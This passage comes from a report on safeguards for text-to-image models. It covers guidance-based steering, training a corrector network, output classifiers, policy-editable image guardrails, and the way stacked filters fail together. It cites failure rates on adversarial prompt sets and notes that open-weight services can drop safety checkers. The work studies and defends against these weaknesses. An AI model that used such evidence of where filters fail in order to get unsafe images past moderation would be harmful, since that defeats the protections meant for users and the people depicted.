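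A company that adapts its own hosted model can repeat the erasure after each update and rerun the safety tests before release. With open weights, users can fine-tune the model after the developer's last erasure. The developer can choose an erasure method that survives fine-tuning better, such as RECE, and can recommend LoRA for adaptation but can't enforce it. Most of the methods Alam and colleagues tested kept more of their protection with LoRA.

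## What can be done during and after generation?

Besides changing a model's weights, a company that hosts it can steer each image as the model generates it and check the result before anyone sees it. In the best published tests, steering removed about three-quarters or more of unsafe output, but often reduced image quality somewhat. Output filters do well on sexual images and much worse on hate, harassment and self-harm.

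### Steering away from a list of words

Most text-to-image models already use a form of guidance to make the picture follow the prompt. At each step the network predicts the noise once with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_0$) and once with the user's prompt ($\epsilon_p$), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon_0+s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_0)$$

where $s$ is the guidance strength. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third prediction, $\epsilon_S$, made with a list of twenty things to avoid, from "hate" to "cruelty". The sampler then uses

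$$\epsilon_0+s\left[(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_0)-\mu\,(\epsilon_S-\epsilon_0)\right]$$

The method sets $\mu$ separately for every number in the latent. Where $\epsilon_p$ exceeds $\epsilon_S$ by at least a threshold $\lambda$, $\mu$ is zero and guidance works as usual. Elsewhere $\mu$ is the size of the difference between the two predictions, multiplied by a large constant and capped at 1. (The published formula has a maximum where the explanation of the cap requires a minimum.)

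Suppose $\epsilon_0=0.10$, $\epsilon_p=0.30$ and $\lambda=0.025$. If $\epsilon_S=0.40$, then $\mu=1$ and the term in square brackets changes from $0.20$ to $0.20-0.30=-0.10$, so the push reverses. If $\epsilon_S=0.05$, the push stays at $0.20$.

Safe Latent Diffusion uses a switch and a capped factor in place of the exact odds that the picture will turn out unsafe. It therefore needs no classifier, but the strength of its guidance doesn't follow the actual risk.

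Schramowski and colleagues also created I2P, the set of 4,703 user-written prompts that later studies adopted. They generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. The rate was 39% without protection and 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the method's four settings, from weakest to strongest. Using the same list as an ordinary negative prompt gave 18%. One of the classifiers, Q16, often flags harmless pictures, and they think most of the remaining 9% were false alarms. A prompt filter would have worked poorly on this set, because a text-toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

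The medium setting tended to add something like a bikini to nude figures, and the stronger settings something closer to a dress. The weakest setting might leave nudity in oil paintings unchanged. A service that allows swimwear might therefore prefer the medium setting for "bathers on a beach, in the style of an old oil painting", but it would have to accept a higher unsafe rate on other prompts.

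Guidance also reduced a bias inherited from the training data. When the team paired the names of fifty countries with the word "body", over 75% of the images for Japan showed nudity without guidance, compared with an average of 35%. The strong setting lowered these figures to 12.0% and about 9%. Countries with high rates without guidance still tended to have higher rates with it.

In a user study, participants judged the guided pictures as good as or better than the originals at least 59% of the time, both in quality and in match to the prompt. But *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) later found that the strongest setting worsened the Fréchet inception distance from 25.2 to 36.5.

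Safe Latent Diffusion works only if the model has learned what the listed words look like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data, while OpenAI chose to filter aggressively. In practice the conflict may be small. When Schramowski's team tried the method on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual images, the combination worked better than filtering alone.

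### Removing part of the prompt's meaning

Another option is to change the prompt's vectors before the denoising network receives them. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, take phrases that describe an unwanted concept and place their vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$. The combinations of these columns form a subspace, and

$$P_C=C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

extracts the part of any vector that lies in it.

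SAFREE first looks for the words that carry the concept. It leaves out one word at a time, averages the vectors of the rest, and measures how far the average lies from the subspace. If leaving out a word gives a distance more than 1% above the mean for the other words, SAFREE treats that word as unsafe. It then replaces the word's vector $p$ with

$$P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

Here $I-P_C$ removes the part of a word's vector that lies in the unwanted subspace, and $P_I$ keeps the result within the space spanned by the prompt. If the concept lies along the first of two axes, $I-P_C$ turns a word at $(0.6,\,0.8)$ into $(0,\,0.8)$, which removes the concept but keeps the rest of the word's meaning.

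The sampler uses the filtered prompt up to a certain denoising step and the original prompt after that. The cut-off is $10/(1+e^{-(1-\cos)})$, rounded, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the original and projected prompts. Yoon and colleagues call this adaptive, but the formula can only give values from 5 to 9. A further adjustment weakens some of the coarse image features that the filtered prompt has strengthened.

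On I2P, SAFREE lowered the rate of nudity from 17.8% to 3.4%, while the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion lowered it to 11.5%. The starting rate is lower than the 39% in the original study because this test counted only nudity. Across four sets of adversarial prompts, SAFREE lowered the rates from between 70% and 99% to between 11% and 58%, so the method still failed on more than half of the hardest set. Generation took 9.85 seconds per image, about the same as with Safe Latent Diffusion and about 45% longer than with a model whose weights had been edited.

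### Separating what to avoid from when to act

Both methods use a single description of unsafe content to define what to avoid, judge whether the current image is heading that way, set the direction of the correction, and help decide how long to apply it. When the harmful and harmless parts of a request overlap, as nudity and bathing do in an old painting, the correction may be too weak or may damage the rest of the scene.

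*Decoupled Safety Control* keeps the description but bases the other decisions on the half-finished image. It is an add-on for an existing guidance method. For Safe Latent Diffusion, it compares two differences at each step: $d^-=\epsilon_p-\epsilon_S$ as evidence about unsafe content, and $d^+=\epsilon_p-\epsilon_0$ as evidence about what the user asked for. It then considers a direct correction and a gentler one that protects the rest of the prompt. If $g$ is the direction in which a correction would push and $h$ the direction that preserves the prompt, it calculates

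$$\pi=\frac{1+\cos(g,d^-)}{2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1+\cos(h,d^+)}{2},\qquad \eta=\max\big(0,\ \cos(g,h)\big)$$

The first number, $\pi$, measures how well the evidence of unsafe content supports the correction. The second, $\kappa$, measures how well the correction fits the user's request, and $\eta$ measures how far suppression and preservation overlap. The algorithm rejects a correction if $\kappa$ is too low, $\eta$ is too high or the affected area is too small. It applies the remaining correction with the highest $\pi$, or uses only the original safeguard if none remains.

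For example, one correction might have $\pi=0.9$ and $\eta=0.7$, and another $\pi=0.6$ and $\eta=0.1$. With a limit of 0.5 on $\eta$, the algorithm chooses the second even though the evidence for the first is stronger. It also makes the correction stronger as $\pi$ rises and weaker when the prompt needs more protection.

The table shows the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity, for images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from three public sets of adversarial prompts. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance on ordinary captions, where lower is better.

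| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | Image distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.0 |
| RECE (edits the weights) | 17.7 | 28.4 | 65.1 | 33.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 32.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.3 |
| SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 21.0 |

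The add-on improved both methods on every set and took only 0.16 seconds more per image with SAFREE. Images followed ordinary captions slightly less closely, with the CLIP score falling from 31.0 to 30.4. Some of the samples are small. Ring-A-Bell has 79 prompts, so the drop from 27.8% to 2.5% is a drop from 22 prompts to 2. The prompts also came from existing collections, so the results don't measure how well the method works against people who adapt to it.

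The researchers reverted the five stages to SAFREE's default behaviour one at a time. Each change raised nudity on MMA-Diffusion from 16.7% to between 39% and 49%, which suggests that the improvement depends on all five.

The gains were smaller for broader harms. On CoPro, a set of prompts in seven unsafe categories, the average rate of inappropriate images fell from 15.3% with SAFREE alone to 8.8% with the add-on. Violence remained the most common harm, at 14.6%.

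### Training a separate corrector

Meng and colleagues blame the loss of quality under many safeguards on the way models store concepts. Unsafe and harmless concepts share the same internal features, so suppressing one damages the other. They call this loss the "safety tax". Their remedy, SafePatch, leaves the base model frozen and trains a second network to correct its noise prediction:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)+S_\phi(z_t,t,c,a)$$

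Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the base model, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $S_\phi$ is the corrector and $a$ is a short instruction such as "Add clothes to the person". The corrector begins as a copy of the first half of the denoising network. It feeds into the base model through layers whose weights start at zero, so it has no effect at the start of training.

Each training example combines an unsafe prompt, an instruction and a picture showing the same scene without the unsafe element. A language model changes only the offending words in the prompt, and the base model generates the picture from the edited version. Safety detectors, a vision-language model and human reviewers then discard poor matches. The corrector also trains on ordinary captioned photographs so that it learns to stay inactive when a request is harmless.

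On I2P, SafePatch lowered the unsafe rate from 27% to 7%. Meng and colleagues write that the other methods remained around 20%, but their table gives 12% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 11% for SafeGen, a fine-tuning method. The difference in image quality is clearer, with SafePatch scoring a Fréchet inception distance of 24.9 on ordinary captions, almost the same as the unprotected model's 25.2, while SafeGen scored 30.0. NudeNet helped select the training pictures and measure the results, which may favour SafePatch.

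A corrector is less convenient than guidance because the developer has to train a new one for each base model and run an additional network at every denoising step. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation may be too much for services that need fast responses, but don't report how long it takes.

### Checking the finished picture

The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion runs after the last denoising step. It uses CLIP to compare the image with a fixed list of concepts. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, put the list at 20 concepts, including "nude", "sex" and "porn". Let $f(x)$ be the vector of the finished image and $c_k$ the stored vector of concept $k$. The checker withholds the image if, for any $k$,

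$$\cos\big(f(x),c_k\big)>\tau_k$$

where $\tau_k$ is a threshold. The user then receives a black picture.

The checker does little about other harms because the listed concepts are mostly sexual. In Meng and colleagues' test, it lowered the unsafe rate on I2P's sexual prompts from 23% to 8%, but only from 32% to 28% on the violent ones. The overall rate fell from 27% to 21%, a much smaller reduction than guidance achieved.

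A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can instead classify images using a written policy. Qu and colleagues gave such models a definition of each forbidden category and asked whether each image was safe. Developers can change the rules by editing the text, but the wording affects the result. OpenAI's GPT-4V had an F1 score of 0.61 when the prompt asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when it included definitions. (F1 combines the share of unsafe images that a classifier catches with the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and a perfect score is 1.) Classifying 1,000 images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes.

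UnsafeBench contains about 10,000 images in eleven categories, taken from the web dataset LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Qu and colleagues labelled the images by hand and tested eight classifiers. The table gives F1 scores for sexual images, the category that most of the classifiers cover.

| Classifier | Trained on | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Not stated | 0.83 | 0.73 |
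| NSFW_Detector | Real images | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | Real images | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The two detectors trained on real images did worse on generated ones, while the one trained on generated images did better. Artistic style accounts for part of the gap. When Qu and colleagues turned unsafe photographs into oil paintings, detectors trained on real images missed more of them as the style became stronger. The filter is therefore likely to be less reliable on requests like the one for painted bathers than its score on photographs suggests. The team labelled images by content regardless of style, so a service that permits classical nudes would count some of these misses as correct decisions.

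Scores across all eleven categories were lower. GPT-4V had the best overall score, 0.71, and the average score for hate, harassment and self-harm was well below that for sexual images. Human judgement is also uncertain here, since the annotators agreed only moderately (0.47, where 1 is complete agreement).

The vision-language models in this test date from 2023, and newer ones may well do better. But newer classifiers still disagree widely, as the four in *No Safe Dose* did.

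### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the service withholds an image. A lower threshold catches more unsafe images but also blocks more harmless ones. Two classifiers tested in UnsafeBench show this trade-off for hateful images. Q16 missed 30.6% of them and wrongly flagged 16.6% of safe images, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%.

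If 100 of every 10,000 images on a service were hateful, then at those rates Q16 would miss about 31 of them and block about 1,640 acceptable images, while GPT-4V would miss about 14 and block about 4,210. Real false alarms should be fewer, because the safe images in the test came from searches for hateful material and were harder to classify than ordinary pictures. But when violations are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can mean most blocked images are harmless.

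A written policy can set the threshold if it specifies how bad each kind of error is. Let $m$ be the cost of showing an unsafe image, $b$ the cost of blocking a safe one, and $p$ the probability that the image is unsafe. Showing it has an expected cost of $pm$ and withholding it $(1-p)b$, so the service should withhold it when

$$p>\frac{b}{b+m}$$

If missing a harmful image is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is a 5% probability that the image is harmful. The same policy can therefore justify different thresholds for nudity and child abuse material, provided the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

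When a filter blocks a picture, a service can make false alarms less disruptive by generating another picture instead of refusing, but with an imperfect filter, each retry is another chance for an unsafe picture to get through. Suppose the filter misses 10% of unsafe images and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and the service keeps trying until a picture passes. For a prompt whose images are 80% safe, about 2.7% of the pictures it finally shows are unsafe. For a prompt whose images are only 1% safe, 92% are unsafe, because far more unsafe images than safe ones pass the filter. With a single attempt, the service would show an unsafe picture for that prompt only 9.9% of the time. The service therefore needs to limit the number of attempts, and the safest response to several rejections in a row is to refuse.

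### Removing part of a picture

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, try to avoid refusing the whole image. Their system first compares the prompt with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts. If it looks unsafe, the model generates a picture that the user doesn't see, and the system divides it into a grid. It adds noise to one patch at a time and measures how much less the picture resembles the harmful concept. Patches that make a large difference are probably the unsafe ones, and the system blurs them:

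$$x'=(1-M)\,x+M\,(G*x)$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $G*x$ a blurred copy, and $M$ a mask that is 1 in the unsafe patches and 0 elsewhere. A false alarm then costs the user a blurred area, and a hostile user gets no clear refusal to learn from. Locating the area takes extra work, though. An eight-by-eight grid, for instance, would require 64 altered versions of the picture.

On the sexual prompts in I2P, the system removed 96.7% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected, compared with 74.7% for the Stable Diffusion safety checker. Other results in the paper are less consistent. On one set of adversarial prompts, the removal rate is 99.5% in the main comparison but 92.8% in a later test of the system's components. The paper also describes its sample pictures as showing fully clothed figures without blurring, although the method as described only blurs. The safety checker still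 flagged the output for 14% to 20% of the adversarial prompts at the chosen threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested five thresholds, but only on adversarial prompts. They didn't report how many harmless prompts each one flagged, so the test doesn't show how much over-blocking redaction would prevent. Blurring also works for only some harms. It can cover a naked body, but a scene may be hateful because of its whole composition, and a partly blurred sexual image of a real person may still harm that person.

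### What the operator can switch off

None of these measures changes what the base model has learned, so the operator of a hosted service can add a concept to the list or adjust a threshold without retraining the model.

Anyone who runs a model with open weights can also leave out its safeguards, and Schramowski and colleagues saw early signs of this in 2022. They gave Lexica's new image generator prompts whose results they knew the Stable Diffusion safety checker would withhold, and it produced the images, apparently without restriction.

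## Can one definition of "unsafe" serve every stage?

One written policy can cover the same harms at every stage, but it can't lead to the same decision at each one. Whether a picture is acceptable may depend on who asked for it, whom it shows and where it will appear, and a developer filtering training data usually knows little of this. The closest published example of a shared policy is LlavaGuard, the classifier that Friedrich and colleagues used in *No Safe Dose* to both clean the training data and evaluate the output.

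### A policy as editable text

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision-language models to check an image against a written policy. The default policy has nine categories: hate and harassment, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. A tenth label is for images that fit none of these.

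For each category, the policy lists what an image "should not" contain and what it "can". Under nudity, for example, it forbids visible genitalia and exposed breasts but allows artistic nudity that doesn't show them. An operator can move a line from one list to the other, or stop counting a whole category as a violation. A service that allows swimwear but no nudity would have to move artistic nudity to the forbidden list before checking its pictures of "bathers on a beach, in the style of an old oil painting". A museum might instead move some of the forbidden nudity to the allowed list.

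The model returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the category that fits best, and a short reason. The category and the rating are separate, so an image can belong to a harm category and still be rated safe. In one published example, an image of a soldier with a rifle at what looks like a checkpoint is rated safe because nothing in it promotes violence or illegal activity.

Helff and colleagues trained the model to follow edits to the policy by taking images that people had labelled unsafe, exempting the violated category in the policy text, and changing the label to safe. In other examples they exempted up to three unrelated categories and kept the label, so the model couldn't learn to pass an image whenever the policy contained an exemption. The dataset has 5,466 examples, including 824 for testing.

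The table gives the test results as percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so random guessing scores about 50%.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe images caught | Policy exception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion parameters | 90.8 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| LlavaGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 88.7 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
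| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 56.0 | 77.3 |
| ImageGuard | 71.0 | 83.3 | 27.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 66.9 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.3 | 0.6 | 66.9 |

The policy exception score measures how well a classifier follows exemptions. It is the harmonic mean of the balanced accuracy $A$ and the share $E$ of exempted images that the classifier correctly passes:

$$\frac{2AE}{A+E}$$

This score favours lenient classifiers. Llama Guard 3 Vision passed almost everything, which is the right answer for every exempted image, and its score of 66.9 is what the formula gives for $A=50.3$ and $E=100$. Solving for $E$ gives a more informative comparison, in which the larger LlavaGuard model handled about 89% of the exemptions correctly, GPT-4o about 82% and ImageGuard about 17%. LlavaGuard had an advantage because its training and test images came from the same collection and were labelled under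 the same scheme.

Helff and colleagues then used one policy for two stages. In an audit of ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs, LlavaGuard assigned about 105,000 images to a harm category but rated only 20,000 of them unsafe. It placed 36,000 in the weapons category, since ImageNet has classes for rifles and tanks, and rated 11,000 of those unsafe. A filter that removed every weapon would have discarded the other 25,000. Of 11,000 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated from I2P prompts, LlavaGuard rated 20% unsafe.

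Three of the team's colleagues each reviewed 105 of LlavaGuard's assessments of real and generated images. They agreed with 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the reasons. They saw the model's answers before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. The four classifiers in *No Safe Dose* often disagreed about the same pictures.

### How well classifiers follow a changed policy

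In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) object that LlavaGuard's users can exempt categories and adjust the rules within them but can't add new ones. Helff and colleagues, who developed LlavaGuard, describe its categories as extendable, but their training examples cover only exemptions, so they haven't shown that a new category would work.

Piao and colleagues built a test from 62 pairs of images, each with an unsafe picture and a version edited to remove the unsafe detail. They labelled the same images under five policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from none under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. They report that classifiers trained on one policy did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

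In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. They combined 265 images with 28 policies they wrote for settings such as medical education, journalism and family protection, making 2,000 test cases. For all but three images, the correct answer is "pass" under some policies and "block" under others, so a classifier can't do well just by recognising risky content.

Song and colleagues' main score, out of 100, measures how well a classifier changes its answer when the policy for the same image changes. QwenGuard-7B, which was built from LlavaGuard's training data, scored 9.6. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5, Gemini 3 Flash 50.6, and the larger of their two models 72.1. That model was 86% accurate on the kinds of policy it had trained on but only 70% accurate on new kinds, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 78% and people 90%. An operator who rewrites a policy therefore has to test the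 classifier again, even if the classifier accepts any policy text.

Song and colleagues' way of labelling images may be more useful to a developer than their classifier. They separate the facts about an image from the decision about it. Three vision-language models record facts such as exposed body parts, a medical setting or a real weapon, and a majority vote settles disagreements. A program then applies the policy's rule:

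$$z_{c,p}(x)=f_{c,p}(A_c(x))$$

Here $A_c(x)$ is the list of facts about image $x$ that matter for category $c$, and $f_{c,p}$ is policy $p$'s rule for that category. The result $z_{c,p}(x)$ is "block" or "pass", and a "block" in any category makes the image unsafe. If the facts are "exposed breast" and "medical setting", a medical policy passes the image and a family policy blocks it.

A developer who stores these facts can apply a new policy to an old dataset without re-examining every image, as long as the facts include the ones the new policy needs. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the facts, although similar models can make the same mistake.

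### What each stage can take into account

The facts stored about an image describe only what it shows. Some rules also depend on the user's request, which isn't available to a data filter. An output filter could use the request, but LlavaGuard is designed to take only the image and the policy as input.

Nudity is largely visible in the image itself, but harassment often depends on context. A picture of someone in clown make-up may be harmless in general but cruel if the prompt named a classmate. Context also matters for a realistic picture of a flooded street, which might illustrate a novel or pass for news. Classifier scores mostly fit this distinction between visible and context-dependent harm. The table gives results, on a scale from 0 to 100, that Piao and colleagues collected for Qu and colleagues' UnsafeBench images. SafeGuard-VL is Piao and colleagues' own model.

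| Classifier | Sexual | Violence | Deception | Self-harm | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 81.9 | 59.2 | 48.1 | 27.9 | 24.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 72.9 | 57.5 | 45.2 | 15.0 | 24.1 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 51.2 | 50.0 | 23.0 | 59.6 | 26.3 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 89.0 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 55.2 | 50.6 |

QwenGuard is the exception, scoring higher on self-harm than on sexual images, possibly because LlavaGuard's default policy allows some artistic nudity and affection that UnsafeBench's labellers may have counted as sexual. If so, part of its low score on sexual images reflects a different definition of "unsafe", which better image recognition would not fix.

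Some exceptions also change meaning between stages. LlavaGuard's default policy allows respectful news coverage of disasters. A photograph in a training set can qualify, but a generated picture of the same scene can't, because no camera recorded it. A developer who copied the exception from the data filter to the output filter could let through convincing fakes of real events.

Training images affect every later user of a model, while an output filter can apply a different rule in each product. If one model serves both a medical publisher and a children's app, the developer can't curate the data to suit the app without making the model worse for the publisher. Lawful images of surgery or classical nudes may be useful in training even if the app should never show anything similar. They may also help with safety, since Schramowski and colleagues' guidance method depends on the model having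 learned what unwanted content looks like.

But the data rule sometimes has to be stricter than the output rule. Thorn warns that models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, so a developer might exclude adult material from the training data even if the service's policy allows some of it in outputs.

### Using classifiers across the workflow

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) discusses using safety classifiers at several stages. The report came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. It describes "online" classifiers, which check requests and outputs while a service is running, and "offline" ones, which clean training data, help build fine-tuning and test sets, and search logs for problems. Records from the online classifiers can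 also show how people use the system and get around its safeguards, which helps with the offline work.

François and colleagues suggest using a slower but more accurate classifier for offline checks than in the live service, for example ShieldGemma with 27 billion parameters offline and Llama Guard with 1 billion live. The live filter has to be fast, and a developer who later searches the logs with the same filter will miss the same violations again.

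Pairing Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma would also change the policy. Llama Guard 3 covers thirteen categories, including elections, privacy and intellectual property, while ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. LlavaGuard avoids this mismatch because both of its models use the same policy text. Its smaller model takes about 0.075 seconds per image, and its balanced accuracy is only two points lower than the larger model's.

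The Convening's proposals are expert advice, mostly about language models, and no experiment tested them on a diffusion pipeline. Of the 20 filters and toolkits in the comparison, only Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts images, and it caught fewer than 1% of unsafe images in Helff and colleagues' test. François and colleagues also note that datasets use incompatible categories, so developers often have to relabel them before combining them, at considerable cost.

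Even an absolute ban needs different tools at different stages. To find known child sexual abuse material in a dataset, a developer can compare each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with a database of confirmed cases. François and colleagues point out that this can't detect new or synthetic material. Enforcing the same ban on a model's output therefore requires other tools.

### When the policy changes

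An operator can rewrite a policy in a day, but a pre-trained model still reflects the data selected under the old one. If the new policy is stricter, the output filter can enforce it at once, although it will block more pictures until someone retrains the model. A looser policy may have no immediate effect. If the old rules removed classical nudes from the training data, allowing them at the output doesn't make the model able to generate them. Loosening the data filters for DALL·E 3 helped only because OpenAI was training a new model.

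*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker way to train a new policy into a language model's weights. The method starts with only the written policy, and a strong language model writes requests that would violate it. It then uses two copies of the model being trained. The "teacher" receives each request together with the policy, and the "student" receives the request alone.

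Some of the generated requests are poor or too easy, so the method keeps those for which the policy makes the most difference. It scores each request $x$ by

$$s(x)=\bar\ell(y_S\mid x)-\bar\ell(y_T\mid x)$$

where $y_S$ is the student's answer, $y_T$ the teacher's, and $\bar\ell$ the average log-probability per token (roughly, per word) under the student. If this is −0.5 for the student's own answer and −2.0 for the teacher's, the score is 1.5. A score near zero means that the student already answers much as it would with the policy in front of it. On the requests with the highest scores, the student then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

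Wu and colleagues tested this on three language models. For one with 7 billion parameters, 50 training steps cut the average success rate of harmful requests across four test sets from 31.5% to 7.0%. Putting the policy in the prompt without training lowered it only to 19.3%. The trained model answered 88.8% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, down from 94.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reduced that figure to 81.6%.

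Wu and colleagues tested PolicyAlign only on text, with one request and one answer at a time, and not on diffusion models. Parts of the method have counterparts in image generation. AlignGuard also has a language model write unsafe prompts, and ESD also trains one copy of a model on the predictions of another. But ESD starts from a word or phrase, while PolicyAlign's teacher can use a page of rules and exceptions. A text encoder trained on captions, such as CLIP, probably couldn't use such a page, so a diffusion version would need another model to turn the policy into pairs of pictures or scores.

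Wu and colleagues also assume that the policy is clear. They leave long, ambiguous or conflicting policies to future work, along with keeping track of successive versions.

### Which parts of a policy can be shared

The evidence supports sharing a vocabulary and a set of facts about images, with separate decision rules for each stage.

| Part of the policy | Can the stages share it? | What has to change |
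|---|---|---|
| Names and definitions of harms | Yes | Each classifier's categories have to match them |
| Visible facts, such as nudity or a weapon | Yes, for training images and outputs | A prompt filter has to infer them from words |
| Absolute bans | Yes | The method of detection |
| Exceptions for art, news or education | Only in part | Whether the exception makes sense for a generated image and for the product |
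| Rules about intent, consent or the person shown | Rarely | Stages with the prompt or account information have to apply them |
| Cost of a mistake | No | Losing a harmless training image matters less than refusing a legitimate request |

For the painted bathers, every stage would share the rule "swimwear is allowed, nudity is not, and paintings are no exception." During curation, the developer could label nudity and painting separately and decide whether to keep classical nudes for other products. For post-training, the developer would turn the rule into pairs of similar beach scenes, one with nudity and one without. Guidance would need a short description of nudity that excludes swimwear. The prompt filter should let "bathers" through, and the output filter would use LlavaGuard's policy text with artistic nudity moved to the forbidden list.

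Each of these translations can introduce an error, so the developer needs a common set of borderline examples, labelled under the current policy, to test them all. The developer should also record which version of the policy each dataset, model and filter is based on. Otherwise, when the policy changes, nobody will know which parts of the system still follow the old version.

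## Do the protections add up when they are combined?

Two protections together usually prevent more than either does alone, but less than one would expect from their separate results, because both tend to fail on the same difficult images. Their false alarms also add up.

In an example with invented numbers, 20% of the images a service's model makes are unsafe. An output filter catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 5% of safe images. Of every 1,000 images, 20 unsafe ones and 760 safe ones get through, so 2.6% of the images users see are unsafe.

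The service then adds a second filter with the same error rates. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, the second catches 18 of the 20 remaining unsafe images. The unsafe share falls to about 0.3%, but the share of safe images blocked rises from 5% to 9.75%. If both filters make identical mistakes, the second blocks no additional images.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that two safeguards miss the same case as

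$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their separate miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Applying the same formula to false alarms gives these results for the invented service:

| Correlation between the filters' errors | Unsafe images that pass both | Unsafe share of images shown | Safe images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 0.3% | 9.75% |
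| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 (identical) | 10.0% | 2.6% | 5.0% |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the number of unsafe images that get past both filters.

### Why safeguards fail together

Two filters can have correlated errors even if they share no code or data, because some images are hard for both. Suppose 80% of unsafe images are easy and each filter misses 1% of them, while each misses 46% of the other 20%. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, 4.2% of unsafe images get past both filters, about four times the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Oil paintings could be a hard group for nudity detectors trained on photographs, so a service might add a second such detector and still miss many of the same painted nudes.

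Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this effect with seven safeguards around a language model. They tested each safeguard separately with hostile prompts and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. The average correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the strongest one, was 0.585, but two runs of the same test with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for how easily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the correlation between the safeguards. Because the test adapted its prompts to each safeguard, it shows which requests were vulnerable but not how often two safeguards would miss the same prompt.

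Two stages that share a classifier are closer to the last row of the table. If the same classifier cleans the training data and checks the output, any kind of unsafe image that it misclassifies as safe stays in the data, the model can learn to generate it, and the output filter will pass it. Using the classifier as a reward in post-training may be worse, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including unsafe images that the classifier misses.

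Separate classifiers can still make the same mistakes if their training labels come from the same source. *InGuard* uses one classifier for prompts and another for half-finished images, but a single multimodal model, Qwen3.7-Plus, labelled the training material for both and then judged the results. If Qwen3.7-Plus consistently misjudges some type of picture, both classifiers may learn the error and the test won't reveal it. InGuard's developers at Alibaba checked about 1,000 of the image labels by hand and found more than 98% of them accurate. This limits the problem, but Qwen3.7-Plus could still consistently mislabel a rare type of image.

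Having different people build each safeguard doesn't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites two recent studies of AI-written code. One repeated the experiment with 48 programs and again found many shared failures. In the other, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

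*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) lists three ways to make classifiers' errors overlap less: use different algorithms, share less training data, and base decisions on different features. Training classifiers to make independent errors may not be enough. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), researchers trained five image-recognition networks this way and found only a slight benefit when all five received the same input. A prompt filter and an output filter examine different things, so they may complement each other better than two output filters would.

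A unified pipeline can use the same written policy at every stage, but each stage needs its own classifier to apply it. The developer then has to pay for separate training data and labels, and decide what happens when the classifiers disagree.

### How false alarms accumulate

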